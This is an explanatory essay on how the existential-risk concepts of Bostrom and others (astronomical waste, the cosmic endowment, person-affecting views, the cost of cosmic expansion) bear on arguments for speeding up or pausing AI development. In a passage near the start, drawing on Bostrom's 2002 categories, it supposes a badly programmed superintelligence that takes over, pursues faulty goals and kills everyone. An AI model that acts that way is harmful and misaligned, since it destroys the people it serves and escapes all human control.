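# How existential risk vocabulary is used to argue for faster AI development

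## What existential risk, the cosmic endowment and astronomical waste mean

Existential risk, the cosmic endowment and astronomical waste are terms from philosophical writing about the long-term future of intelligent life. An existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Astronomical waste is the value lost when delays in expanding into space leave that endowment unused. Much of this vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed it at Oxford in the early 2000s and mostly used it to argue for caution with powerful technology. Other writers have since used the same terms, or the reasoning behind them, to argue for building advanced AI sooner.

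Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, summed up the duty of a utilitarian (someone who judges actions by the total well-being they bring about) as "Minimize existential risk!" In November 2026, wolajacy gave roughly the opposite advice on the discussion site LessWrong. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy wrote that never developing superintelligence would be "a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk" and that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". The second phrase reverses the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superhuman AI would kill us all.

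Superintelligence has a fairly settled meaning in this debate. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as an intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it was good only at chess. The definition would also cover a superintelligence grown from brain tissue, but the argument about how fast to proceed concerns AI.

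Neither statement treats existential risk as a small matter. wolajacy grants that AI brings a moderate existential risk but thinks the alternative is worse. People on both sides can therefore care whether humanity survives. Much of their disagreement is about how many outcomes the word "existential" covers and whose lives to count.

### Existential risk covers more than extinction

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person is affected). A stolen car is a personal risk that the owner can endure, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. Genocide is terminal for a whole people. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and "terminal" includes outcomes in which the victims survive but are irreversibly crippled. The definition therefore also covers risks that would "permanently and drastically curtail"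 the potential of intelligent life. An existential catastrophe is the event in which an existential risk comes true.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. But it includes any sufficiently bad outcome that people can't rule out on the evidence they have. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the first test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. Disputes about existential risk from AI are therefore about probabilities that people have to estimate before they know the facts.

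Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* keeps both halves of the definition and specifies that the potential at stake is potential for *desirable* development. It divides existential catastrophes into four classes based on technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as is physically feasible.

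- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, whether because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off and stays level.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a form that is very bad compared with what was possible and that nobody can repair.
- Subsequent ruination, or later ruin: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and afterwards destroys them.

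These classes replaced a set from 2002 (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers), and the two lists match only roughly. A single cause can lead to outcomes in more than one class. The 2002 paper lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs, where it turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills everyone in the process. The paper lists it again among the shrieks, where it takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given, so that the future contains only a sliver of what was possible and desirable.

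People who say that never building superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe can appeal to the second class, permanent stagnation. But the definition requires the stagnation to be permanent. A thirty-year pause may do a great deal of harm, but on the ordinary reading it is a delay that leaves humanity's potential intact. Anyone who says a pause meets the definition has to argue that it would never end, or that something else would destroy humanity's potential in the meantime.

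Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that a delay could also count as an existential risk if a large part of what makes a future desirable is that people alive today get to take part in it. Even a smooth and safe transition to an advanced civilisation eighty years from now would then be a major existential risk, because nearly everyone now living would be dead by then (barring a breakthrough in life extension, or widespread freezing of the dead in hope of later revival). He described whether this condition holds as a deep problem about value and declined to settle it. The definition is awkward because two people can agree on every fact about a delay but disagree about what is "desirable", and so about whether the delay is an existential catastrophe.

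### The cosmic endowment and the cost of leaving it unused

The enormous numbers in this literature all come from the same kind of estimate. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, starts from the energy a civilisation could collect by surrounding a star with solar panels, which would power about 10^42 computer operations per second. Dividing by a rough estimate of the human brain's computing rate gives at least 10^25 human-equivalent minds per star. If each star shines for a billion years, and a year of such a life is worth no more than a healthy human year now, the endowment is at least 10^54 years of healthy life, which implies roughly 10^20 reachable stars. Arbital fairly calls this working "extreme handwaving". It assumes that minds can run on computers and that their lives would be worth living, and without the first assumption the estimate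 is many orders of magnitude lower.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) show how much estimates of the number of future lives depend on such assumptions. They estimate about 10^14 if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. If it spreads across the Milky Way, they estimate 10^36 with biological people and 10^45 with digital ones. They use "human" for any descendants of comparable moral status, including non-biological ones, and Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is similarly broad.

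An opportunity cost is the good that someone forgoes by choosing one course over another. Astronomical waste is the opportunity cost of delay in using the cosmic endowment. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, so each year of delay forgoes good lives that their energy could have supported. Bostrom estimated the loss at about 10^29 potential lives per second of delay if minds can run on computers, and at more than ten trillion per second if they can't.

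Some writers use "astronomical waste" more loosely, for the value lost if humanity dies out. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), collects examples in its reference entry on the term. The two meanings tend to support different responses, because concern about delay is a reason to hurry and concern about extinction is a reason to slow down wherever hurrying is dangerous. A reader who meets "we must avoid astronomical waste" can't tell from the words alone which meaning the writer intends. The EA Forum entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for the broader idea and keeps "astronomical waste" for the value lost through delay, which is how the 2003 paper used it.

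Nobody knows which future will happen, so writers on both sides usually compare options by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 50 percent chance of saving ten people, for example, has an expected value of five lives. This method behaves oddly when the stakes are this large, because the largest scenario that anyone takes seriously mostly determines the result. Greaves and MacAskill point out that if we expect 10 billion people per century for a million years, even a 50 percent chance of there being no future people would only halve the expected number. But a 1 percent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years would multiply it by a hundred.

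One can reasonably distrust a method that lets unlikely outcomes dominate like this. Greaves and MacAskill think their case holds under many different assumptions, but they concede that it may depend on how one treats very small probabilities. The same doubt applies to arguments for faster AI development that appeal to trillions of forgone lives, since they rely on the same scenarios of huge future populations.

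Greaves and MacAskill use "longtermism" for the view that we should be particularly concerned that the far future goes well, and "strong longtermism" for the view that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. The far future here starts about a hundred years from now. Neither view by itself implies that AI should be built quickly or slowly. That depends on further beliefs, above all about how dangerous AI is and how dangerous the world would be without it.

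### Whose lives count

The sums above are based on the impersonal view, which gives full weight to the lives of all possible future people, including those who may never exist. A person-affecting view counts only what happens to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and holds that failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody.

An invented example shows how the best choice for people alive now can differ from the best choice for future people. A thousand people, each with forty years left to live, can switch on a machine. If it works, it cures ageing, gives each of them a thousand extra years, and makes it possible for a billion more people to live in the future. If it fails, it kills everyone immediately. If they switch it on today, it has a 10 percent chance of failing. If they leave it to a later generation, after all thousand have died of old age, the chance falls to 1 percent.

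| | Chance that the machine kills everyone | Expected years left for each person alive now | Expected number of future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on now | 10% | 936 | 900 million |
| Wait | 1% | 40 | 990 million |

On the impersonal view, the community should wait, because waiting adds 90 million people in expectation, which far outweighs the interests of the thousand people alive now. On the person-affecting view, it should switch the machine on now, and counting the later generation doesn't change this. As Bostrom notes in the 2003 paper, any choice this large alters who has children with whom and when, so different people would be born under each option, and hardly any future person would "exist anyway".

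The result depends heavily on the thousand extra years. With them, people alive now do better by switching on at any risk below about 96 percent. Without them, switching on now gives each person 36 expected years instead of 40, so the person-affecting view also recommends waiting. A person-affecting view therefore favours speed only if the technology would arrive in time to greatly benefit people already alive. Bostrom made the same distinction in 2003. If no living person will survive long enough to benefit, a person-affecting view makes reducing existential risk one important cause among several. If some might, a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the danger of catastrophe against that of dying of old age first. A total utilitarian, who takes the impersonal view, should still choose safety over speed whenever they conflict.

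A phrase like "everyone dies" can mean that several billion people each die of old age, or that humanity goes extinct and the people who might have come after never exist.

### Telling the arguments apart

Some advocates of faster AI development name, quote or link to a longtermist work, so a reader can check what they took from it. Others borrow the vocabulary without citing a source. "Existential risk" has been in circulation for more than twenty years, and a person can pick it up without having read any of the philosophy, so its use in an argument for speed is often not enough to show that the writer has reversed Bostrom's reasoning. wolajacy's two lines are borrowings of this kind, one of a technical term and the other of a book title. Still others reach a similar conclusion independently, as when a doctor argues from opportunity cost that people die each year a cure is delayed.

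The criticisms a writer can fairly face depend on which of these they have done. Only someone who cites a work can misreport it. Someone who borrows a term may have changed its meaning, which is worth pointing out but is a smaller fault. Someone who argues independently may be wrong, but hasn't misrepresented anyone else's views.

An argument for faster AI development sometimes follows from the original premises. Bostrom's maxim is to minimise existential risk, and it does not specify which policy does that. If good evidence showed that delaying AI raises the total risk, a reader who accepted the whole 2003 argument would have to favour speed. The case for speed then depends on how good that evidence is.

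Sometimes a writer reaches the conclusion by openly changing the premises, for example by rejecting the impersonal view and arguing from the interests of people now alive. This isn't deceptive, and Bostrom did this in the last section of the 2003 paper. The question is then whether the new premise is a good one.

Sometimes the conclusion rests on a selective reading, in which the writer uses part of a source's argument but omits a premise or qualification that the source's conclusion depends on. The obvious example is quoting the 2003 paper on the cost of delay but leaving out its later discussion of the risk of never expanding into space at all. A conclusion reached this way may still be true, but the source no longer supports it.

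Advocates of caution can make the same mistake by quoting Bostrom's "Minimize existential risk!" as advice for everyone. He addressed it to standard utilitarians, and went on to say that people with a person-affecting view have to weigh speed against safety.

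## The 2003 argument about delay, and what is lost when half of it is quoted

Bostrom's maxim "Minimize existential risk!" comes from the third of the four short sections of *Astronomical Waste*. In the first two, he seems to argue for developing technology as fast as possible. The real conclusion is easy to find, since the paper is only seven pages long and he already says in the abstract that utilitarians should maximise safety rather than pace. But the memorable part is the numbers, which come before the maxim.

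### Where the estimate of 10^29 lives comes from

Bostrom opens with an image of suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms", and then estimates how many lives the wasted energy could have supported.

In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, an abridged version of which came out in 2002, the astronomer Ćirković had already tried to calculate the loss from delay. The stars in the supercluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way constantly turn usable energy into waste heat. Ćirković assumed that a future civilisation could use a tenth of that energy for computing, and that one person amounts to about 10^23 bits of information. On those assumptions, each century of delay means forgoing about 5 × 10^46 human lives. Bostrom thought this method too generous for a lower bound, because no known technology comes close to using energy that efficiently.

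His own estimate has three inputs, all of them rough:

- The Virgo Supercluster (the same group of galaxies) contains about 10^13 stars.
- Computers powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second.
- A human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second, or fewer.

Multiplying the number of stars by the computing power of each gives 10^55 operations per second. Dividing by the computing power required for one brain gives 10^38 minds running at once. If each lives for a century, that makes 10^38 lives per century. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

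In case minds can't run on computers, Bostrom also supposes that each star could support ten billion biological people, or 10^23 across the supercluster. The same division gives about 3 × 10^13 lives per second, and he states the lower bound as more than ten trillion, or 10^13. The figure in the script of a popular video, *An animated introduction to longtermism (feat. Robert Miles)*, is 100 trillion, roughly three times the result of the division. An error of any size in this figure makes no difference to the choice between speed and safety.

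These losses are lives that never begin, not deaths. One reader of the video script complained that talk of "lives lost" and "lives saved" applies people's feelings about deaths to such lives. That's a fair complaint about the wording, though on the impersonal view these lives still count.

### The case for speed and its reversal

In the second section, Bostrom turns the estimate into a moral argument. He assumes that the future lives would be worth living, and considers this a modest assumption because most people think lives today are. On that assumption, bringing the settlement of the supercluster forward by one second would add 10^29 worthwhile lives, a benefit that hardly any charity could match.

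Bostrom says the argument works for people who value friendship, character or beauty, as well as for utilitarians who count only pleasure. They only have to agree that one person's good life counts for no less because many others are also living well, or because it happens later. He thinks the argument can hold even if both conditions are weakened somewhat. At this point in the paper, utilitarians seem to have a reason for what he calls "the greatest possible urgency".

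In the third section, Bostrom withdraws the recommendation because an existential catastrophe could prevent humanity from ever settling the stars. Up to that point, he has assumed that settlement will happen and has asked only when. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. A slight change in the probability that settlement ever happens therefore matters more than a change in its date.

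The video script explains this with a graph of value over time. Faster progress shifts the whole curve slightly to the left, and the gain is the thin strip between the old and new curves. A catastrophe removes everything under the curve from that date on.

### How large a cut in risk justifies a delay

In Bostrom's numerical example, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

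Suppose that the future is worth V per year and that, barring catastrophe, it will end T years from now. The probability of existential catastrophe is r if humanity goes ahead today, and s if it waits d years first. The expected values are:

- Going ahead now: (1 − r) × V × T
- Waiting d years: (1 − s) × V × (T − d)

If the risk of existential catastrophe is r without a delay of d years and s with it, and the future could last T years, waiting is better whenever r − s is greater than (1 − s) × d/T. Since 1 − s can't exceed 1, any cut in risk larger than d/T is enough. If T is one billion years, a cut of one percentage point justifies a delay of 10 million years, and a cut of one in 100 million justifies a delay of ten years.

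V cancels out of the comparison because delay and catastrophe both destroy a fraction of the same total. The break-even point is the same whether the future could hold 10^29 new lives per second, ten trillion, or one. So the most quoted numbers in the paper have no bearing on whether to hurry, though the length of the future matters a great deal.

| How long the future lasts | Cut in risk that is enough to justify a ten-year delay |
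|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million years | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 100 |
| 100 years | 1 in 10 |

The EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste reaches a similar answer from cosmology. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so it probably loses little more than one part in 10 billion of its potential each year, and observations seem to fit this, even allowing for the expansion of space. Failing to use its resources for a decade would then waste about a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade would mean an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much. The 0.1 percent is only an illustration, and the comparison favours delay only if delay would reduce that risk.

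The rule can also favor speed. If waiting ten years would *raise* existential risk by one in 100 million, humanity should hurry. Bostrom uses "safety" to mean the probability that humanity eventually settles the stars, so a faster policy can increase safety.

Advocates of caution sometimes argue for delay without showing that it would reduce the risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) answers unnamed "techno-utopians" who say that humanity loses a galaxy for each year AI is delayed. It replies that humanity could lose the whole cosmos through extinction. This is a short version of Bostrom's reasoning, and a good answer to someone who has considered only the galaxies lost to delay. But the passage then concludes that the prudent path is to delay AI and bring the risk down to a negligible level, such as 0.001 percent per century. That conclusion also depends on the premise that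 going slowly reduces the risk, which may well be true but doesn't follow from the size of the cosmos.

### What a defender of speed can fairly deny

The case for accepting a delay depends on adding up welfare, not discounting the future, and the delay actually lowering the risk. A defender of speed can reasonably reject any of these assumptions. But the cosmic argument for speed also depends on the two ethical ones, so rejecting either would undermine that argument too.

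Salon's *How Elon Musk sees the future* (2022), a hostile account of longtermism, objects to the way the paper adds up welfare. It says this treats people as containers for value, when they matter for their own sake. Someone who accepts this objection has no reason to think that extinction outweighs everything else merely because so many people would never exist. But they also can't argue for speed by citing ten trillion lives lost per second of delay. The remaining case for speed is the ordinary good that AI could do for people, such as curing their diseases.

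Giving up the assumption that welfare adds up across people may change less than it seems to. Suppose only *average* welfare matters. If the average covers only people alive now and those who come later, enlarging an already large future population barely changes it, so the huge numbers matter little. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) adds a background population, meaning everyone whose welfare our choices can't affect, such as people who have already died. When this population is vast, each additional happy person raises the overall average slightly, and the benefits accumulate as the future population grows. Survival can then be astronomically important even to someone who cares only about averages. The result requires future people to be noticeably better off than the background population, and it depends on the size of that population, which nobody knows.

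Discounting has a more drastic effect. If each year of delay makes a good thing worth 1 percent less, a ten-year delay loses nearly 10 percent of the future's value, as though the future lasted only about a century. Making up for that loss takes a cut in risk of up to ten percentage points. Few moral philosophers would accept that a person's welfare matters less merely because the person lives later. Uncertainty is a better reason to discount. If civilisation has a 0.1 percent chance of ending each year, whatever we do about AI, the future lasts a thousand years on average, and a cut in risk of about one percentage point makes up for a ten-year delay. Whether such risks would persist once humanity had spread into space is a separate dispute.

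A person who discounts future lives at 1 percent a year should also stop appealing to the cosmic endowment. At that rate, a life a thousand years from now counts for about a twenty-thousandth of a life today, and most of the stars in the supercluster are millions of light years away.

Many people seem to hold a more moderate position. They take existential risk seriously but deny that it outweighs everything else, so they reject the literal exchange rate of 10 million years of delay for one percentage point of risk reduction. At that rate, assuming a billion-year future, a five-year delay that cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points would achieve 2,000 times the reduction needed to justify it. Someone can think it absurd to hold back a cure for cancer for five years for such a slight and speculative benefit, and still accept the same delay for a cut of ten percentage points. People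 with this view will want to know how much a particular delay would reduce the risk.

The remaining assumption is that delay lowers the risk. A defender of speed can reject it and still accept everything else in the paper, including the cosmic stakes. It is also the only one of the three assumptions that evidence about AI could settle.

Two papers from 2026 show what the assumption involves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models an AI laboratory deciding whether to pause. Some of the danger comes from each further step in capability, and a pause stops it. The rest comes from the laboratory's existing situation and continues during the pause. A pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only if what the laboratory learns about safety in the meantime reduces the danger by more than the extra exposure adds. The model adds up the danger over time into a total H, and the probability of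 catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In one worked example, a 12-month pause cuts H from 1.386 to 0.511, which lowers the probability from 75 percent to 40 percent.

That is an enormous benefit, but it is little evidence about real pauses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same two percentages and explains that the drop to 40 percent sets the productivity of safety research in the model, so the benefit of the pause is an input. The paper treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and also tries 25 percent, where a pause with the same proportional effect on H leaves a risk of about 10 percent.

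By Bostrom's reasoning, a one-year pause is worth it if it cuts the risk by only one in a billion, and 35 percentage points is 350 million times that. A pause could be a million times less useful than these models assume and still be worth it. For anyone who accepts his other premises, almost all that matters is whether a pause lowers or raises the risk. But nobody can estimate such small effects, or even tell whether they are positive or negative. A pause might lower the risk by letting safety research catch up. It might also raise the risk by letting less careful developers catch up, and then it would fail Bostrom's test however long the future is.

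### Who has cited the paper for speed

There are very few documented cases of anyone citing the paper as a reason for haste, and the two closest cases don't argue for building AI sooner. Even so, advocates of caution sometimes say that accelerationists must have stopped reading before the third section.

The better-known example is Elon Musk's. According to Salon, he retweeted a link to the paper on 24 May 2022, and the original tweet called it "Likely the most important paper ever written". Deccan Herald's *The techno-futuristic philosophy behind Elon Musk's mania* reports that Musk reposted the link "with this line", which could lead readers to attribute the praise to him. Salon concedes that a retweet isn't always an endorsement but argues that this one was, partly because Musk had recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and wants to settle Mars quickly. Bostrom was more cautious,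 and told a journalist by email that Musk doesn't seem to follow any one school of thought.

Even if Musk meant to endorse the paper, readers can't tell from a retweet which half of it he had in mind. Settling Mars fits both halves, since it would start humanity's expansion into space and, as Musk sees it, insure against a disaster on Earth. On AI, his public statements at the time were closer to the paper's conclusion. Deccan Herald quotes him in 2023 describing AI that far exceeds the smartest human as an existential risk and "potentially the most pressing one". It would be wrong to say he used the paper to argue for faster AI.

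The other case is *The astronomical sacrifice dilemma*, a LessWrong essay. It cites the loss of 10^29 lives per second and treats any delay in harnessing the universe's energy as directly opposed to the goal of creating value. This is an argument for haste, but the essay assumes that a superintelligence already exists and asks how it should divide its resources between collecting energy and supporting the people then living on Earth. It doesn't discuss how soon to build the superintelligence.

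Ćirković did argue for haste, but he based this on his own estimate and was writing about space, not AI. He warned that an "overly conservative approach" to settling space might already have deprived humanity of a substantial fraction of the experiences it could have had. He also thought that a civilisation confined to a small region is more exposed to existential risk, which would be another reason to hurry. That is compatible with Bostrom's premises, but the reasoning is much weaker for a technology that could itself cause an existential catastrophe.

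At least one defense of speed, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, correctly reports that Bostrom puts safety ahead of speed. It argues that his reasoning doesn't carry over to AI because he was writing about risks, such as an asteroid, that would permanently eliminate all intelligent life on Earth. This open disagreement deserves an answer on its merits, but it describes Bostrom's paper too narrowly. His definition of existential risk also covers outcomes that intelligent life survives, and a future run by AI systems might or might not be one of those outcomes.

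Journalists writing about longtermism have also quoted half the argument. Deccan Herald gives the figure of ten trillion lives per second and describes the calculations as "urging the colonizing of space", but leaves out Bostrom's conclusion that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Salon includes both parts and calls reducing existential risk the more important conclusion. But it presents settling space as soon as possible as an additional duty, whereas Bostrom argues that speed should give way whenever the two conflict.

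### How "astronomical waste" came to mean extinction

Longtermists have changed the paper's vocabulary more than its opponents have. They began using "astronomical waste" more loosely, to mean the value lost to extinction, as the examples in the EA Forum entry show. In 2012 Carl Shulman wrote of the expected "Astronomical Waste" if an asteroid impact drove humanity extinct. Siebe Rozendal wrote in 2019 that extinction "would be an 'astronomical waste'". Gwern Branwen linked to Bostrom's paper to support the claim that extinction would lose "literally astronomical amounts of utility".

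All of them are faithful to Bostrom's conclusion, since he did think extinction would be far worse than delay. But they use his name for the smaller problem, delay, to refer to extinction. A longtermist who tells a defender of speed that the phrase is really about extinction is therefore wrong about how the paper uses it.

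## How much of the reachable universe a delay costs

One argument for faster AI development is that the universe is expanding, so some galaxies pass out of humanity's reach every year. The cosmic endowment, meaning the resources humanity could eventually use, is therefore shrinking as well as going unused. If superintelligence will carry civilisation to other galaxies, then it seems superintelligence should come as soon as possible, even at high risk.

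People who state this argument in print tend to reject it. Dickens (2024), in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, favours a pause in AI development and reports having heard that "we need to build AI ASAP even if the risk is high", because the reachable region of the universe is shrinking. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) raises the similar idea that receding galaxies might seem to call for "a grand strategy of haste", in order to answer it. Neither names anyone who holds the view, and an actual advocate might argue it better. But the reachable region is shrinking, and cosmologists know the rate well enough to calculate how much of it a delay would put out of reach.

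### Why galaxies go out of reach

Gravity binds the Milky Way to the 54 other galaxies in its Local Group. Beyond the group, the space between galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) assumes the standard cosmological model, under which the largest distances will eventually double every 12 billion years.

A traveller heading for a distant galaxy is like a runner on a rubber track. The runner covers a kilometre a minute, and the track doubles in length at the end of each minute. The runner passes one kilometre of the original track in the first minute, half a kilometre in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. The total never reaches two kilometres, so the runner can never reach a flag that stood three kilometres away at the start. Someone who sets off a minute late, after the first doubling, never reaches the original one-kilometre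 mark.

At the universe's actual expansion rate, a light signal leaving Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now less than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those in the observable universe. Astronomers can see the early history of many galaxies beyond that distance. In about 150 billion years, only the Local Group will still be within reach.

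Nothing in known physics seems to rule out settling such distant places. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe how a civilisation might do it:

1. Machines take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. Each new collector powers more mining, so on their assumptions the job takes only about 31 years.
2. Electromagnetic launchers fire self-copying probes straight at distant galaxies. Each probe has a payload of about 30 grams and a rocket to slow it down at the far end.
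3. On arrival, the payload builds more probes from local material, and these settle the rest of the galaxy.

Sending two probes to every galaxy they could reach at 80 percent of the speed of light would take the swarm's whole output for about six hours.

The plan requires AI, since the probes have to run themselves. But Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show how puzzling it is that no aliens have reached us, not to argue for haste. They expect AI and self-copying machines within the next few millennia, and say that if humanity survived for a million years and spent nearly all its energy on amusement, it could still easily power the launches.

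### One part in five billion a year

The edge of the affectable universe comes about one light year closer each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost is about three times the fractional change in radius:

3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion a year, or about three galaxies. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies that civilisation can reach, a delay is worth it when it reduces existential risk by at least the same fraction. This is the break-even rule from the 2003 argument, with lost galaxies in place of lost time.

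| Delay | Galaxies lost | Share of the affectable universe lost | Cut in existential risk that is enough to pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 3 | 1 in 5 billion | 0.00000002 percentage points |
| 10 years | about 30 | 1 in 500 million | 0.0000002 percentage points |
| 100 years | about 300 | 1 in 50 million | 0.000002 percentage points |

Waiting a century would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk from 10 percent to 9.999998 percent. A reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of 50 million years, five times the delay in Bostrom's example.

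The figures that circulate on forums are roughly right. The EA Forum entry gives a loss of one part in 10 billion a year, about half of Ord's rate. Dickens overestimates the loss. He assumes that the region will be usable for another billion years and that its volume grows with the cube of the time available, so a century's delay leaves 99.99997 percent of it, a loss of one part in 3 million. That is about 15 times what Ord's rate implies. A more common mistake is to apply the right percentage to all of the roughly 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe instead of only the reachable ones, which makes the number lost about 20 times too high.

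Dickens concludes that speeding up AI isn't worth it even if the chance of catastrophe is only 0.001 percent. On his figures, a century's delay would have to remove at least 3 percent of that risk to be worthwhile. His assumption that the delay would make AI safe easily meets that threshold.

### Is the relative loss the right measure?

A century's delay loses about 300 of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies, while cutting existential risk by one in a million saves 20,000 on average. An advocate of speed could still point out that three galaxies a year is thousands of stars every second, and say that no emergency in history compares with it. Ord grants that the absolute loss is beyond normal comprehension, but thinks the relative loss is what matters for most purposes. This seems right on the impersonal view, since the remaining galaxies are valuable for the same reasons as the ones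 lost.

The advocate might reply that the loss of the 300 galaxies is certain, while the 20,000 are speculative. That's a fair point if nobody can tell whether waiting makes AI safer or more dangerous. In that case, the galaxies lost to delay are a reason to build AI sooner, but only as a tie-breaker. They don't justify building it "even if the risk is high", because any noticeable reduction in a high risk is worth far more than those galaxies.

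Better technology can also outweigh the loss from a delay. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach 116 million bright galaxies, and probes launched at 80 percent of it 762 million. Ord's figures put the loss from waiting a billion years at only about 20 percent of the galaxies. A civilisation that waited that long for the faster probes would still reach several times as many galaxies as one that launched the slower probes now. A superintelligence might invent the faster probes sooner, but the comparison shows that the date of departure matters little next to the technology a civilisation has when it leaves.

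The possibility that alien civilisations might claim galaxies first, which an advocate of speed could also cite, adds little urgency. Two frontiers that spread at the same speed meet halfway between their moving edges, so leaving a year late shifts the meeting point by at most half a light year. That is again a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of light years involved.

These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density, which may be wrong. Ord reports that measurements put the relevant quantity within about 10 percent of the value this requires, but they don't exclude other models. In some of these, travellers could eventually reach any galaxy, which would remove the premise of the argument for haste. In others, expansion would eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart, leaving civilisation less time. But a ten-year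 delay would do as much harm as a tenth of a percentage point of existential risk only if that end were no more than about 10,000 years away.

### How much burning stars add

Delay also wastes starlight, and the size of this loss depends on what a future civilisation can use as fuel.

If a civilization can use only starlight, a year's delay also wastes about one part in 10 billion of the lifetime output of a star like the sun, which shines for about 10 billion years. Adding this to the loss from galaxies that become unreachable brings the total to roughly one part in 3.5 billion for each year of delay. Many stars are smaller than the sun and burn for much longer, which would make the loss smaller.

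A more capable civilisation could extract energy from the matter itself. According to Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a star turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into energy over its whole life. Dropping matter into a black hole releases about 5.7 percent of its mass as light. If a civilisation could do this on a large scale, a year of unused starlight would waste about one part in 15 trillion of the star's mass, thousands of times less than the loss from expansion.

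### Would it be better to wait for a colder universe?

Sandberg and colleagues argue that energy does most good when used late, whereas counting unused starlight as a loss suggests using it early. They suggest that astronomers may see no aliens because advanced civilisations are lying dormant until the universe cools. They call this aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation.

The argument depends on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information:

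E = kT ln 2

Here k is a physical constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the waste heat. Halving the temperature halves the energy needed to erase a bit. Computers can in principle avoid most erasures by computing reversibly, but they must still erase bits to correct errors.

Sandberg and colleagues assume that the heat goes into the cosmic background radiation, the afterglow of the Big Bang. This radiation is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to a minimum near 10^-30 degrees. A unit of energy would then allow 10^30 times as many erasures as it does today. By this estimate, the mass of the Earth alone, saved until then, could power more computation than a civilisation could get by burning the observable universe now. Real hardware might not benefit from such extreme cold. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that below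 about 10^-8 degrees, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. Even at that temperature, a unit of energy would still allow a few hundred million times as many erasures as it does today.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the heat doesn't have to go into the background radiation. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of the computer and into something else. Today's universe is full of hot and cold objects that haven't yet reached the same temperature. A machine can use the heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one to erase bits, and put the disorder into the cold object. Each bit erased uses up one bit's worth of the order that the temperature difference provides, whatever the temperature of the sky. So a civilisation can erase bits now without giving up a larger reward later.

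Waiting would start to help only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought it all to a single temperature. Bennett and colleagues accept that the original calculation works in that situation. The civilisation could then exploit only the temperature difference between its warm matter and the cooling sky, and it would do far better by waiting than by using up each small difference as it appeared. Bennett and colleagues also caution that their model leaves out some effects of expansion, such as the thinning of the radiation.

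The rebuttal looks stronger than the original argument. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that a store of order can be used instead of energy to erase information, but they say that making one presumably takes work unless it occurs naturally. Bennett and colleagues point out that a great deal of order does occur naturally. Two years later, Ord notes the challenge and treats the enormous gain from waiting only as an upper bound.

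Neither side supports the premise that early use is best. If Sandberg and colleagues are right, early use wastes almost everything the energy could have done. If Bennett and colleagues are right, erasing a bit takes the same resources now as it would much later, so using matter early brings neither harm nor benefit. An advocate of speed who accepts the rebuttal can still say that matter must be under someone's control before it can be saved. Both papers support that claim. In the first, civilisations expand early and then go dormant, and in the second, the cooling sky is an additional incentive to take control of as much of the universe as possible.

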